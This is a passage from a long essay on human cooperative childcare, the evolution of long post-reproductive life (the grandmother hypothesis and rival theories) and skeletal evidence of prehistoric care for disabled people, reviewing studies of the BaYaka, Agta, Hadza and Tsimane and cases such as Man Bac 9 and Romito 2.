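| Hadza, Tanzania | Holding over the first four years | 31% |
| !Kung, southern Africa | Physical contact over the first 20 months | 20–25% |

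Some of this variation comes from differences in method. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to study two peoples whom anthropologists had placed at opposite extremes. The !Xun of Namibia, like the !Kung, had a reputation for intensive mothering, and the Baka of Cameroon for sharing the care of their babies. In more than 500 hours of observation, mothers held children under 30 months about equally often, in 27 per cent of half-minute intervals among the !Xun and 28 per cent among the Baka. Other people held them in 15 per cent of intervals among the !Xun and 24 per cent among the Baka. The Baka do share care more, partly because digging yams with a baby on one's back is difficult, but the difference between the two peoples is much smaller than their reputations suggest.

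The BaYaka figures are similar. Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2023), in *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, followed 18 children under four for 12 hours each and found that people other than the mother gave 40 to 50 per cent of every kind of care they recorded. Fathers gave about 6 per cent of close care and alloparents about 36 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2023). For each child, most of the alloparents' care came from a few people. The anthropologist Gül Deniz Salalı explains in SAPIENS's *To Raise Children, We Must First Raise Parents* that many alloparents are children. She describes small girls carrying toddlers through swamps, and notes that nursing mothers gather more food when children aged four to seven come along, because the children play with the babies. A child can therefore help her family while she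 still eats more food than she produces.

It is harder to show that mothers need this help. Kramer and Veile estimate that each 10 per cent increase in help saves a mother about 165 calories a day, but they found that help had no detectable effect on the gap between births, the number of surviving children or the weight of infants. A survey of 808 children, *Children's Caregiving and Growth in Northwestern Tanzania*, likewise found limited evidence that support from particular carers improves growth.

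These results are weaker evidence against Hrdy's argument than they seem. In the Tanzanian survey, only 12 of the 808 children received care only from their mother, and a comparison of children with two helpers and children with four is weak evidence of how a child with none would fare. Extra help may also go to the families that are struggling most, which would hide its benefits. Hrdy's claim that shared care was indispensable in our evolutionary past remains plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from how much it takes to raise children and from the fact that mothers everywhere get help.

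### Help from people who are not family

Unrelated people provide a substantial share of childcare in some hunter-gatherer societies, although the Tsimane gave little lasting support to needy non-kin. Chaudhary and colleagues gave radio sensors to everyone in six camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, and three BaYaka camps. For five to nine days, the sensors recorded who was within three metres of each of 49 children under four. Unrelated campmates accounted for about 30 per cent of the children's close contact with people other than their mothers, as much as brothers and sisters did. In other hunter-gatherer societies with suitable data, unrelated people provided 30 to 40 per cent of the childcare that did not come from mothers.

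This share is large partly because children often had more than 20 unrelated campmates. The average one accounted for less than 2 per cent of a child's contact, but two or three were usually much more involved, and the top three together accounted for about 20 per cent. The child probably knew these people well, so they were hardly strangers in the modern sense.

The 30 per cent is an upper limit on how much care non-kin gave in these camps. The sensors recorded everyone in range, whether they were feeding a child or just sitting nearby, so a toddler in a crowd of playing children registered many contacts at once. Chaudhary and colleagues also counted anyone more distantly related than a first cousin as unrelated. The Tanzanian survey is better evidence of active help. More than half of its 808 children had received demanding care, such as feeding, washing or nursing when sick, from distant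 relatives or non-relatives, although the survey does not separate these two groups.

*Testing adaptive hypotheses of alloparenting in Agta foragers*, by Page, Thomas and colleagues, gives clearer evidence of what non-kin want in return. The study recorded contact within 1.5 metres between 85 Agta children and 147 possible alloparents (1,701 pairs), and counted a household as needy if it had more children than people to provide for them. Among close kin, a large increase in a household's need (two standard deviations) raised the odds of contact with its children by 49 per cent. Among non-kin, it raised them by 1 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. An equally large increase in how much the two households helped each other raised the odds by 29 per cent among non-kin and 18 per cent among close kin.

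Page and colleagues suggest that unrelated people may avoid needy households because those households can give little help in return. They also cite a study in which the Mosuo, farmers in south-west China, gave farm labour to needy relatives but not to needy non-relatives. The Agta study measured closeness and the Tsimane study measured food, so their similar results are fairly strong evidence that people outside the family do not give much sustained help because of need alone, even when small children would benefit.

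This evidence also bears on a dispute over whether to call humans cooperative breeders. Kramer, in *Allocare*, uses the term, as Hrdy does, because human mothers rarely raise children alone. Most biologists who study other animals use it more narrowly, for species in which adults that could breed stay at home and help raise another's young. Such systems evolve among close relatives and depend on kin selection. In communal breeding, by contrast, several mothers share the care of their young, and they need not be related because all of them benefit.

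Chaudhary and colleagues argue that neither term fits hunter-gatherers. Adults of reproductive age who were not having children accounted for only 6 per cent of the children's contact among the Agta and 4 per cent among the BaYaka. People under 17, who were mostly too young to have children, accounted for 54 per cent in both groups. The anthropologist Barry Bogin has proposed a separate term, "biocultural reproduction". Much of this dispute is about definitions, and both sides agree that mothers get a lot of help. But Chaudhary and colleagues are right that the helpers are too varied for a single explanation. A sister shares genes with the child, a neighbour may expect help with her own baby, and a ten-year-old in a playgroup is mostly there to have fun.

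### Investment or response to helplessness?

People might support children because children grow up to produce food and have children of their own. If so, raising them is an investment, and that explanation gives little reason to expect care for adults who will never be productive. Alternatively, the long helplessness of human infants may have left people ready to respond to anyone who is helpless, including a paralysed hunter.

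Parents give their children much more food than they get back, but in evolutionary terms they gain descendants. A Tsimane son receives about 390 calories a day more than he gives until he is about 15, and returns about 280 a day in his early twenties. Even if he keeps this up for five years, his parents recover less than a quarter of what they gave him. Mothers get some food back in old age, but fathers on average never become net recipients.

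Care for healthy children fits both accounts. Evidence about disabled children is more informative, but it is mixed. A Neanderthal child at Cova Negra in Spain lived to about six with a serious congenital condition, but there have also been societies where parents killed some disabled newborns.

People's reactions to crying fit the idea that they respond to helplessness. In the BaYaka study, about 220 bouts of crying did not resolve quickly. Michigan Public reports that carers responded to half of these within 10 seconds and to 90 per cent within 25 seconds. They comforted the child and never scolded. Alloparents handled more than 40 per cent of crying bouts without the mother. Ten seconds is too short to work out a child's prospects, so distress itself seems to trigger the response. But soothing a baby for a few minutes takes little effort, and the Agta results suggest that sustained help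 from non-kin depends more on what the households do for each other.

In *Caring for people with disability and human growth*, the neuroscientist Javier Bernacer (2024) makes the boldest case for a link between caring for infants and caring for adults. He argues that upright walking narrowed the birth canal, so babies had to be born early and needed long care, and that by at least two million years ago our ancestors had extended this care to people with disabilities. He presents this as part of a defence of the value of disabled people, and concedes that drawing causal conclusions from evolutionary studies is risky. Even if the dates are right, infant care coming first would not show that disability care grew out of it.

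The archaeologist Lorna Tilley objects to treating childcare and care for disabled people as the same thing. She developed the bioarchaeology of care, a method for inferring from a skeleton and its setting what help a person needed and probably received. Tilley accepts that some of the skills overlap, but says that caring for someone with a continuing disability involves "qualitatively different sets of actions and motivations" and perhaps more complex thinking. Babies develop in familiar ways, whereas someone nursing a paralysed man has to work out what is wrong, prevent complications and adjust as his condition changes.

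Halcrow and colleagues reply that this undervalues infant care by treating it as simple and instinctive. They compare infants with a man in prehistoric Vietnam who appears to have been paralysed in all four limbs. He needed others to feed him, wash him, keep him warm and remove his waste. Babies need all of this too, as well as breastfeeding, carrying and rocking, and mothers have to learn how to do much of it.

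Halcrow and colleagues' argument about the work of care is persuasive, and it may explain how people were able to nurse disabled adults. BaYaka children begin looking after babies at about age four, so almost every adult in a camp has years of practice at feeding, carrying and cleaning someone else. But the argument does not answer Tilley's point about motivation. A baby is light, usually has a devoted mother nearby, and needs less help each year, whereas a paralysed adult is heavy and may need more. People who know how to care for him may still be unwilling to do it for 20 years. None of the childcare studies tests whether people who readily help infants also help disabled adults.

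### When mothers lack support

Hrdy found that human mothers' commitment to a newborn varies with the support they can expect. Ape mothers seldom reject a healthy infant, but human mothers who lack help, or who already have more children than they can feed, are more likely to hold back care or, in extreme cases, abandon the baby. Hrdy saw a parallel in marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose mothers also depend heavily on helpers and sometimes desert their young when help is scarce.

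Research on modern mothers is broadly consistent with this, though it concerns distress rather than commitment. *Lonely, stressed-out moms* reports that a lack of social support, especially from the mother's own relatives, is consistently associated with depression and other mood disorders around the time of birth. This does not prove that isolation causes the illness, since depression can also drive people away.

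Hrdy's finding complicates both accounts of why people support children. A baby is equally helpless and unproductive whether or not its mother has help, but a mother with help can give more, much as Tsimane parents gave more when they had more to spare. People's ability to care for their families may also depend on wages, pensions and public services. If states and firms withdrew these, private care could decline even if nobody had started to value relatives by their output.

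## Did long old age evolve because older people were useful?

A mother who needs help often turns to her own mother, but on a simple view of natural selection, few women should live long enough to be grandmothers. Selection removes a harmful gene only if its carriers leave fewer descendants. A gene that stops the heart at 20 soon disappears because most of its carriers die childless, but one that stops the heart at 60 doesn't affect how many children a woman has if she had her last at 40. Such late-acting genes should have built up until hardly any women lived long after their last birth. Hamilton expressed this reasoning mathematically, with a force of selection that weakens as reproduction declines. Most versions of the theory predict what biologists call a "wall of death" around the age when fertility ends.

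Forager women typically have their last child at about 38, and many live well beyond that age. Their life expectancy at birth is only 30 to 35 years, largely because so many children die. About 40 per cent of Hadza women live past 50, and these women regularly reach their seventies, according to *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits*. They live mostly without modern medicine, so something else must explain their long lives. If the explanation is older women's work, usefulness helped to produce the human lifespan, which would give the premise some biological support.

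### The grandmother hypothesis

In the best-known version of this idea, long old age evolved because older women helped feed their grandchildren. As African dry seasons became harsher, plants that store water and starch in underground tubers spread. A young chimpanzee can feed itself on soft fruit soon after weaning, but a small child isn't strong enough to dig up tubers and needed an adult to do it. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes how this could have led to longer lives. A mother with a newborn had less food to spare for her older children, but her own mother, if she no longer had babies, could help feed them. The younger woman could then have her next baby sooner. Women who aged a little more slowly could help for longer, so they left more grandchildren, some of whom inherited the slower ageing. Over many generations, lives grew longer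 and births came closer together.

The idea came from fieldwork among the Hadza, which Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (1997) describe in *Hadza Women's Time Allocation, Offspring Provisioning*. In 1985 and 1986, two of them lived in a series of five camps and made about 1,700 rounds, noting what everyone was doing. Women past menopause spent 36.8 hours a week getting food, compared with 27.6 for women of childbearing age, and they spent most of the extra time digging tubers. The foraging time of mothers who were not nursing accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in their children's weight changes, but that of nursing mothers accounted for only 13 per cent. Grandmothers foraged most when the youngest grandchild was newborn and less as it grew.

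The evidence that this foraging fed the older grandchildren is weaker. Among weaned children whose mothers were nursing, those whose grandmothers foraged more gained more weight (a correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for the mother's and child's own foraging). But when the researchers adjusted for the season instead, the correlation fell to zero. Children may simply have gained weight in the seasons when everyone foraged more, although adjusting for the season could also hide a real effect. The sample was also small, with 25 weight changes and eight nursing mothers. Only four of the eight older women who helped were the children's grandmothers. The others were a great-grandmother, two aunts and a more distant relative. This matters less than the small sample, because an aunt is as closely related to a child as a grandmother is.

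### Grandmothers in the records

Parish registers allow much larger tests. *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women* (Lahdenpera, Lummaa and Helle, 2004) used records of 537 Finnish women and about 2,300 Canadian women from farming communities of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In both countries, women had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. In Finland, this seems to be because people whose mothers were still alive started their families 2.4 years earlier, had their first few children closer together and raised more of them to the age of 15.

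Healthy or prosperous families might have long-lived women and many children, which would produce the same pattern without any help from grandmothers. Lahdenpera and colleagues therefore adjusted for wealth and compared people who began having children before their mother died with brothers and sisters who began afterwards. They also found that people who lived in the same village as their mother had more children than those who lived over 20 kilometres away. A living grandmother made no difference to a child's survival in the first two years, when babies depended on their mother's milk, but improved it between the ages of two and 15. Good family health would not easily explain this difference, because it ought to protect babies as well.

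The benefit shrank as grandmothers aged. Grandchildren were 12 per cent more likely to survive to adulthood if their grandmother was under 60 when they were born, but only 3 per cent more likely if she was older. Women's death rates also began to rise faster at about the age when their own children stopped having children. Lahdenpera and colleagues take this as a sign that selection for survival weakened once women could gain no more grandchildren. The timing fits the hypothesis, but the physical decline that comes with age could also explain the rise.

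More recent research finds that the benefits of having a grandmother are less consistent. *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) cites another study of pre-industrial Finland in which young children survived better if they had a grandmother aged 50 to 75, but not if she was older. Infants did best when their grandmother was alive but lived in a different house. One explanation is that an old woman in the same house competed with the children for food and attention. In some matrilineal societies, where descent passes through women, children with a living maternal grandmother are more likely to die, and many studies elsewhere find no effect.

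Page and colleagues' own research shows how few years a grandmother may have to help. They observed 78 Agta children and analysed the care given by 29 grandmothers. An average Agta woman has her last baby at about 41, still has dependent children until 52, and is in failing health by about 59. That leaves her only about seven years to help. Grandmothers under 52 were caring for any given grandchild in 17.7 per cent of observations. This fell to 9.2 per cent among those aged 52 to 59, largely because they had more grandchildren to look after. It then fell to 0.2 per cent among those over 60, a very large drop, though there were only six women in that group.

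Many children had no grandmother to help them. Only 28 per cent of the Agta children received any care from their mother's mother, and 10 per cent from their father's mother. In Finland in 1790, 36 per cent of children had a living maternal grandmother, compared with 80 per cent in the 1950s. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* argues that early death limited how strongly grandmothering could select for longer life. Grandmothering could still have had this effect if the women who survived made a big difference at the ages when children needed them most. The Agta may also be an unfavourable case for the idea, because they have many children and die young. BaYaka grandmothers provide about four times as much direct care as Agta grandmothers.

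### How a surplus of food becomes descendants

Grandmothers are not the only older people who produce more than they eat. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, built a model to estimate how strongly selection would favour survival at each age if people shared their surplus food. The model starts with a group that pools its food and gives everyone the same fraction, *E*, of what he or she needs. When *E* is 1, everyone has enough, and fertility and survival are at their highest. When it is lower, the model multiplies fertility and divides the risk of death by

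*Z* = *E*(*γ* + 1) / (*E* + *γ*)

where *γ* determines how quickly hunger does harm. If *γ* is 0.3 and the group has 80 per cent of the food it needs, *Z* is about 0.95, so births fall by about 5 per cent and deaths rise by about 6 per cent. With half the food it needs, births fall by 19 per cent and deaths rise by 23 per cent. Anyone who produces food raises *E* for the whole group. The model converts the resulting births and survivals into a faster rate of population growth. The contribution of 60-year-olds, for example, is the growth the group would lose if nobody of that age could forage.

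Davison and Gurven applied the model to data on women and female chimpanzees. The table shows how much of their lifetime food production is still to come at each age. It also shows this for hunter-gatherers' contribution through births.

| Age | Chimpanzees' food | Hunter-gatherers' food | Horticulturalists' food | Hunter-gatherers' births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 66% | 64% | 37% |
| 40 | 7% | 45% | 40% | 8% |
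| 50 | 2% | 24% | 21% | About 0% |

A 50-year-old forager has finished having children but still has about a quarter of her lifetime food production ahead of her. A chimpanzee of that age has almost none left, partly because few chimpanzees live that long and partly because they never produce much more than they eat.

A surplus that helps the group grow does not by itself make a gene for longer life spread, because the food also feeds people who don't carry the gene. The model therefore multiplies the benefit by the giver's average relatedness to the group, *r*. It also multiplies by *k*, the probability that people who received food when young will share food when they are older. If everyone took food as a child and shared none as an adult, *k* would be zero and older people's generosity would not select for longer life.

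These two numbers make a big difference. If everyone in the group is as closely related as parent and child (*r* = 0.5) and cooperation is perfect (*k* = 1), the food a woman produces between 50 and 80 does as much to pass on her genes as having another three to five children. If relatedness is 0.2, which is about right for clusters of BaYaka and Agta households that share food, and people cooperate half the time, the food is worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child. If she shared with her whole camp, where average relatedness is about 0.1, its value would halve to about 0.4. The percentages in the table show when people produce food. They would be the same in all three cases, so we can infer little from them about how strongly selection favoured longer life.

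Davison and Gurven call their result a proof of concept. It shows that food sharing could have favoured survival long after the last birth, if people shared with close relatives or reliable partners. The result probably understates the effect of food, because in several societies older men produce larger surpluses than older women.

### Rival explanations

Some biologists explain menopause more by mothering than by grandmothering. According to this mother hypothesis, women stop having babies in midlife because late births are risky and the children they already have still need them. This would explain why women live to perhaps 60, when their youngest child is independent, but not why they live much longer. In *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause*, Aimé, André and Raymond (2017) simulated populations in which decisions about reproduction could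 evolve freely. Their results did not support the mother hypothesis, and menopause evolved only when the simulations included both grandmothering and cognitive resources.

Another theory gives men a larger role. On this account, husbands and wives both become more productive with age, and at some point they do better by feeding their children and grandchildren than by having more babies. This fits the Tsimane well, since grandfathers there give their grandchildren nearly twice as much food as grandmothers do. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, tested the underlying arithmetic by simulating forager families under 7,776 combinations of assumptions. With a birth every four years, families in which the mother had her last child at 38 produced an average of 148 calories a day more than they ate over her adult life. If she kept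 having children until 50, the family fell short by 78 calories a day, and if she continued until 60, by 248. Young couples with several small children usually cannot feed them all, so somebody has to produce a surplus. Growing children also helped, supplying about 60 per cent of their own needs on average.

Hagen shows why continuing to have children into old age would have put women at a disadvantage, but the simulation does not track who gives food to whom, so it cannot show whether grandmothers, grandfathers or the whole camp fed the young families. Births in the simulation also continue on schedule however hungry the family is, whereas in reality a food shortage might delay the next pregnancy.

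A third theory is that older females stop breeding because they would otherwise compete with their own descendants. In a species where females leave home to breed, a young female is unrelated to the group she joins. If her sons stay, she gradually becomes related to more of the group. By the time she is old, a young newcomer's baby may be her grandchild, but her own baby would be unrelated to the newcomer. If there is not enough food for both babies, the older female has more reason than the newcomer to forgo breeding.

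Chimpanzees live in groups like this, and in 2023 researchers reported menopause in the wild community at Ngogo, Uganda. Females' fertility there drops from about age 40 and ends at about 50, much as in women. White, Lukas and colleagues (2025), in *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees*, used DNA from most of the adults to measure how relatedness changed with age. In their model, selection favoured an end to breeding from about 40 within the subgroups that spent most time together, as the theory predicts. Grandmothers' help is unlikely to explain menopause at Ngogo, because daughters usually move away and an old female probably cannot tell which infants her sons fathered.

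But Ngogo may be unusual. In other chimpanzee communities, few females live past 50 and menopause is rare or absent. The difference could be because people have brought disease and other dangers to those communities, or because Ngogo has exceptionally good conditions. The conflict theory is also better at explaining why an old female would stop breeding than why she would stay alive, since she still eats and her relatives would face even less competition if she died. And it does not fit the Agta well, because couples there often move between camps, so we wouldn't expect a woman to become more closely related to her neighbours as she ages.

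Smit and Robbins (2025), in *Post-reproductive lifespan in wild mountain gorillas*, found that seven of 25 females had lived at least ten years past their last birth. This is hard to explain by help for relatives or competition with them, because both male and female gorillas usually leave the group they were born in, so old females have few relatives nearby. Smit and Robbins think the mother hypothesis may fit better, but long life after breeding could also be a by-product of favourable conditions. These gorillas no longer face leopards, although the seven females had never received veterinary care.

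The evidence for usefulness is better in toothed whales. Female killer whales, short-finned pilot whales, belugas and narwhals all live long after they stop breeding. Old female killer whales lead their families to food, especially when salmon are scarce, and their grandchildren survive better while they are alive. Asian elephant grandmothers also help their daughters' calves survive, but *Menopause in nonhuman mammals* reports that many elephants continue to breed into their sixties, so a species can have helpful grandmothers without menopause. Chimpanzees and gorillas may have females that live past their last birth but give their grandchildren little help. The ape findings weaken the case that usefulness explains why women stop having children. They are weaker evidence against the idea that usefulness helped lengthen human lives, since people commonly live for decades after their last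 child and other apes rarely do.

### Contributions other than food

Older people also mind children, teach and settle quarrels, and these kinds of work end at different times. Childminding takes less strength than digging tubers, but the Agta results suggest that frailty can end a woman's childminding too. Someone who can barely walk may still be able to teach.

Davison and Gurven also modelled the value of teaching. They assumed that children were taught for ten years from the age of ten and learned to forage twice as fast. Under the most favourable assumptions, this raised the group's growth from 1 per cent a year to between 1.06 and 1.12 per cent, making it 6 to 13 per cent larger after a century than it would have been without teaching. When teaching took up a lot of time, older people made the best teachers because their own output had fallen, so the group lost less meat than if a hunter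 in his prime had stopped to teach.

Knowledge can also make other people more productive. Hagen points out that children find a lot of their own food only if the band camps where food is easy to gather, and older people know more about where such places are. One old woman's advice could help thirty people, whereas a tuber she dug up would feed only a few. *Stay social, stay young* (Iannuzzi, Narboux-Nême and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback in which culture made long life more valuable and longer lives gave people more time to acquire and pass on culture. This seems plausible, but an elder whose knowledge many others share is as easy to replace as the hunter in Tooby and Cosmides's example.

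Settling disputes takes no strength and little mobility, but it requires clear speech and other people's trust. Its effect on survival is very hard to measure. A band that feeds an old woman who no longer forages may still benefit from her, unless a severe stroke or advanced dementia has ended any such contribution.

### When the usefulness ends

If the grandmother hypothesis or the broader theory of food sharing is right, people live to 70 partly because, over many generations, 60-year-olds produced more than they ate. This link between survival and productivity partly supports the premise. But it works through genes that slow ageing, which selection favours according to their average effect, so a woman doesn't age faster because she has no grandchildren or has stopped digging tubers.

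In models, long life can evolve whether or not younger adults support the old, so we cannot infer from its evolution whether families went on feeding old people who had become a burden. In one version of the model in *Caring for parents*, younger adults give grandmothers no support, but living past the end of fertility can still evolve if a grandmother's care more than doubles a grandchild's chance of survival. Long life can also evolve in Davison and Gurven's model, which assumes that the group feeds everyone according to need, including the oldest.

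Many of those who reached old age would have needed such help for a while. Food production falls steeply when hunter-gatherers are in their sixties and horticulturalists in their seventies, and the most common age of adult death is between 65 and 75. People therefore often receive more than they give in their last years, as Tsimane mothers do. Selection for usefulness can explain why a woman's body lasts until then, but not why anyone would feed her afterwards. Her children may feed her out of attachment, because she needs it, or because they hope for the same treatment one day. Some societies, however, have abandoned or killed people in her position. In pre-industrial Finland, infants may have competed with a grandmother living in the same house, which suggests that some families kept old women even when this harmed the children. Those families may have had little choice, though, if the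 grandmother owned the house.

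## What do skeletons show about long-term care in prehistory?

Archaeologists can seldom tell from an old woman's bones whether anyone fed her in her last years. Frailty leaves few marks on a skeleton, and most diseases leave none. A crushed knee or a deformed spine is easier to see, and if the bones show that the person lived with it for years, other people may have helped. Lorna Tilley designed a method for interpreting such cases, called the bioarchaeology of care.

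### How the method works

Before Tilley, researchers who found a skeleton with signs of a disabling condition sometimes said the person had probably received care, but more often ignored the question. Tilley's *Tender hands* sets out four stages for answering it.

In the first stage, a researcher describes the damaged bones, the grave and the community's way of life, and tries to diagnose the condition. In the second, the researcher estimates how the condition affected the person. Modern medicine is a good guide to the symptoms, because tuberculosis or a compound fracture did much the same to a body thousands of years ago as it does now. The effect on daily life depends more on the setting. A stiff hip is less of a problem for someone who mends nets than for someone who has to cross a mountain pass twice a year. The researcher then decides whether the person probably needed help to survive.

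If so, the third stage is to work out what the help consisted of, how long it lasted and how many people gave it. Some of this is fairly certain, because people with high fevers have always needed water and people who cannot move have always needed someone to turn them. Researchers cannot recover details such as which herbs or prayers were used. In the fourth stage, the researcher considers what the care suggests about the community and perhaps about the patient's character. Tilley admits that this last part is speculation, though she thinks it has a solid basis. Each stage depends on the one before, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the list of nursing tasks will be wrong too.

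Tilley divides care into direct support, such as feeding and nursing, and accommodation, such as adjusting tasks or routines so that an impaired person can take part. People often need both at different times. In *A disabling injury reveals interpersonal care among hunter-gatherers in Patagonia*, Romano, Serna and colleagues (2022) describe a man who broke the top of his shinbone, at the knee. They infer that others first helped him with basic tasks, then made allowances for him as he became more independent. Tilley describes the reverse order, accommodation followed by direct support, for a woman from an early farming community in Italy whose tuberculosis eventually destroyed part of her spine.

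This distinction affects what a case can show about productivity, because a person who only needs accommodation may still do plenty of work. In a poster that appears in Nutcracker Man's *Bioarqueología del cuidado* (2022), Tilley and Tony Cameron assess someone who could manage every essential daily activity alone but could not hunt or work bone, stone or wood, and they conclude that this person needed care. When archaeologists report that somebody needed care, they may therefore mean anything from round-the-clock nursing to a slower pace when the group travelled.

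Tilley and Cameron's *Introducing the Index of Care* presents a web application that takes researchers through the four stages and prompts them to consider each kind of evidence. The application does not calculate an answer. Two people can still reach different conclusions about the same skeleton, but it is easier to see where they disagree.

The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler and other critics doubt that bones can show care at all, and Kessler notes that wild primates survive some severe injuries without help. Skeletal evidence of care is most convincing when the person could not have found food or kept clean alone.

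### Man Bac 9

About 4,000 years ago, people at Man Bac in northern Vietnam buried a young man whose skeleton archaeologists call Man Bac 9. In *Paralysis and severe disability requiring intensive care in Neolithic Asia* (2009), Oxenham, Tilley and colleagues diagnosed him with Klippel-Feil syndrome, a rare condition in which some of the vertebrae are fused from birth. His formed a single rigid block from the top of the neck to just below the shoulders. The top vertebra had also fused to his skull, and the top two had set in a twisted position. His head tilted upwards and to the right, and he had to turn his whole upper body to look to the side.

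In the MercatorNet interview *The neolithic age sets a high standard for compassion*, Tilley explains what probably happened next. When the boy was about 14, an accident seems to have pushed the rigid block across the free vertebra below it and damaged his spinal cord. He lost all movement in his lower body. He kept some use of his arms, but not enough for anything that required strength or dexterity, and he died about 10 years later.

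Like the infants Halcrow and colleagues compared him with, he needed other people to feed him, wash him and remove his waste. They also had to turn him regularly, because paralysed people who lie in one position develop pressure sores, which can become infected. Turning him only four times a day would add up to about 14,600 turns in 10 years. Tilley thinks that they also massaged him and nursed him through serious illnesses, that he probably needed a special diet, and that by the end he could no longer sit up without help.

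The extent of his paralysis is the weakest inference. Oxenham and colleagues concluded that it affected at least his lower body and at most all four limbs, but Tilley and Oxenham treat him as quadriplegic in *Survival against the odds*, which proposed the new method. If his hands worked better than Tilley believes, he could have twisted cord, shelled nuts or watched a baby. He still could not have fetched his own food, and Oxenham and colleagues estimated that he was incapacitated for a decade or more.

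His community was not especially well fed. *High prevalence of adult and nonadult scurvy*, a 2024 study of 26 adults and 44 younger people from the site, found that scurvy was common and that those who had it tended to die younger. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, not calories, so these people may not have been hungry, but they were hardly looking after him out of abundance. But the study also describes Man Bac as a site in transition to farming, so they probably moved less often than mobile foragers and may never have had to carry him far.

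Tilley points out that his carers would have known almost from the start that he would not recover and would probably need more help over time. She lists several possible motives, including habit, love, duty and the hope of similar treatment in return. She accepts that nobody can read motives from bones, but believes that compassion must have played a large part. She also infers that he had a strong will to live, which seems reasonable, since people with spinal injuries can die if they stop cooperating with their care. Her inference that he had an engaging personality is a guess, because families also nurse difficult people.

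It is also unclear who looked after him. Tilley expects that most members of a small group would have been involved, at least by doing the work that his carers could not do. But two determined parents and a sister could have done most of the nursing themselves. The case is strong evidence that somebody gave him years of demanding care without expecting him to work again, but it is only weak evidence about how far beyond his family the care extended.

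### Romito 2 and her relative

Few other cases are as extreme, but several come from foragers, for whom long-term care was harder.

| Person | Years ago | Impairment | Time survived with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cova Negra child, Spain | Unknown | Malformed inner ear, probably Down syndrome | At least 6 years, from birth |
| Liang Tebo youth, Borneo | 31,000 | Loss of left foot and lower third of the shin | At least 6 to 9 years |
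| Romito 2, Italy | Over 12,500 | Dwarfism, with stiff elbows and hands | 17 to 20 years, from birth |
| Windover boy, Florida | 7,500 | Severe spina bifida | About 15 years, from birth |
| Napa man, Philippines | Metal Period | Severe injury to the right leg | Unknown |

In 1963, excavators in the Romito cave in southern Italy uncovered two people in one grave, a short adult with an arm around a much smaller adolescent. For *A 12,000-Year-Old Case of NPR2-Related Acromesomelic Dysplasia* (2025), Fernandes, Llanos-Lizcano and colleagues recovered DNA from the inner ears of both. The adolescent, Romito 2, had two copies of a harmful variant of NPR2, a gene that affects bone growth. This gave her acromesomelic dysplasia, a form of dwarfism that mainly shortens the forearms, lower legs, hands and feet. She was 110 centimetres tall. The adult was her mother or sister and probably carried one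 copy of the variant, which may be why she was only 145 centimetres tall.

Romito 2 would have found it hard to travel far over rough country, and her elbows and hands had limited movement. But she lived to late adolescence, ate a diet like that of the other people buried in the cave, and showed no more signs of poor nutrition than they did. Fernandes and colleagues take this to mean that her family group looked after her.

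The step from diet to care is the weakest part of the argument. Romito 2's diet suggests that she got a fair share of the food, but she may have done enough work to earn it, so the case is better evidence of accommodation than of nursing. Archaeologists had long thought that she was probably a boy. Tilley wrote in *Tender hands* that the condition made normal male hunting and gathering impossible, and in *Accommodating difference in the prehistoric past* she treats Romito 2 as a probable male whose dwarfism limited his part in his peers' work. Nobody knows how these foragers divided work between the sexes. But if girls did less long-distance hunting and more work around camp, the DNA result means that Romito 2 may have been more productive than Tilley supposed.

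The grave also fits the idea that care depends on kinship, since the person buried beside her was her parent, child or full sibling. But we don't know whether whoever arranged the bodies was also family.

### The child from Cova Negra

Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *The child who lived*, base their case on one fragment of bone from around a child's right ear. The fragment was found among animal remains from a 1989 excavation at Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The layer it came from is undated and had been disturbed. About 77 per cent of the archaeological material in that layer was Middle Palaeolithic, a type mostly made by Neanderthals in Europe, and the rest was later. Other Neanderthal fossils from the cave are between 146,000 and 273,000 years old, but this child could have lived at a different time.

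Because the layer was mixed, the researchers first had to establish whether the child was a Neanderthal. They compared the shape of its inner ear with those of 29 Neanderthals and 50 fossil and living members of our species, and calculated a 94 per cent probability that the child was a Neanderthal. The development of a small canal in the bone suggests that the child was over six when it died.

Scans showed several malformations, including a swollen balance canal, a small cochlea and a greatly enlarged channel leading from the inner ear. Together they would have caused severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo. Conde-Valverde and colleagues considered six syndromes that can include such defects and found that only Down syndrome was compatible with everything they saw.

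Most of the argument for unusual care depends on the diagnosis of Down syndrome. A child with only deafness and poor balance needs watching, but may eat and grow normally. Babies with Down syndrome often have weak muscles that make it hard to suck, and they learn to walk and talk late. The researchers cite five prehistoric infants with the condition, none of whom lived beyond 16 months. They also describe a chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived for 23 months. Its older sister helped look after it, and it died after she stopped helping.

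Five infants are too few to show how long such children usually lived. As late as 1929, when medicine could do little for them, their life expectancy was nine years, so surviving to six was not extraordinary. Conde-Valverde and colleagues argue that the mother must have needed help from others. She probably did, but mothers also get help with healthy babies in every forager society where researchers have timed childcare.

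They also argue that sick children are a good test of whether people cared for each other only in the hope of being repaid, because children can do so little in return. But healthy children can do little in return too, so the test depends on what the adults expected this child to do later. Down syndrome is uncommon, so people in a small band might never have seen it before and may have thought that this child was just slow to walk.

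### Damaged legs in Borneo and the Philippines

*Surgical amputation of a limb 31,000 years ago in Borneo* (Maloney, Dilkes-Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes a forager who died at 19 or 20 without a left foot. New bone had covered the stump, which takes at least six to nine years, and the small size of the remaining bones suggests that the foot was lost in childhood. The researchers concluded that someone had cut off the leg deliberately, arguing that an accident would normally have crushed the bone and an animal bite would probably have infected it.

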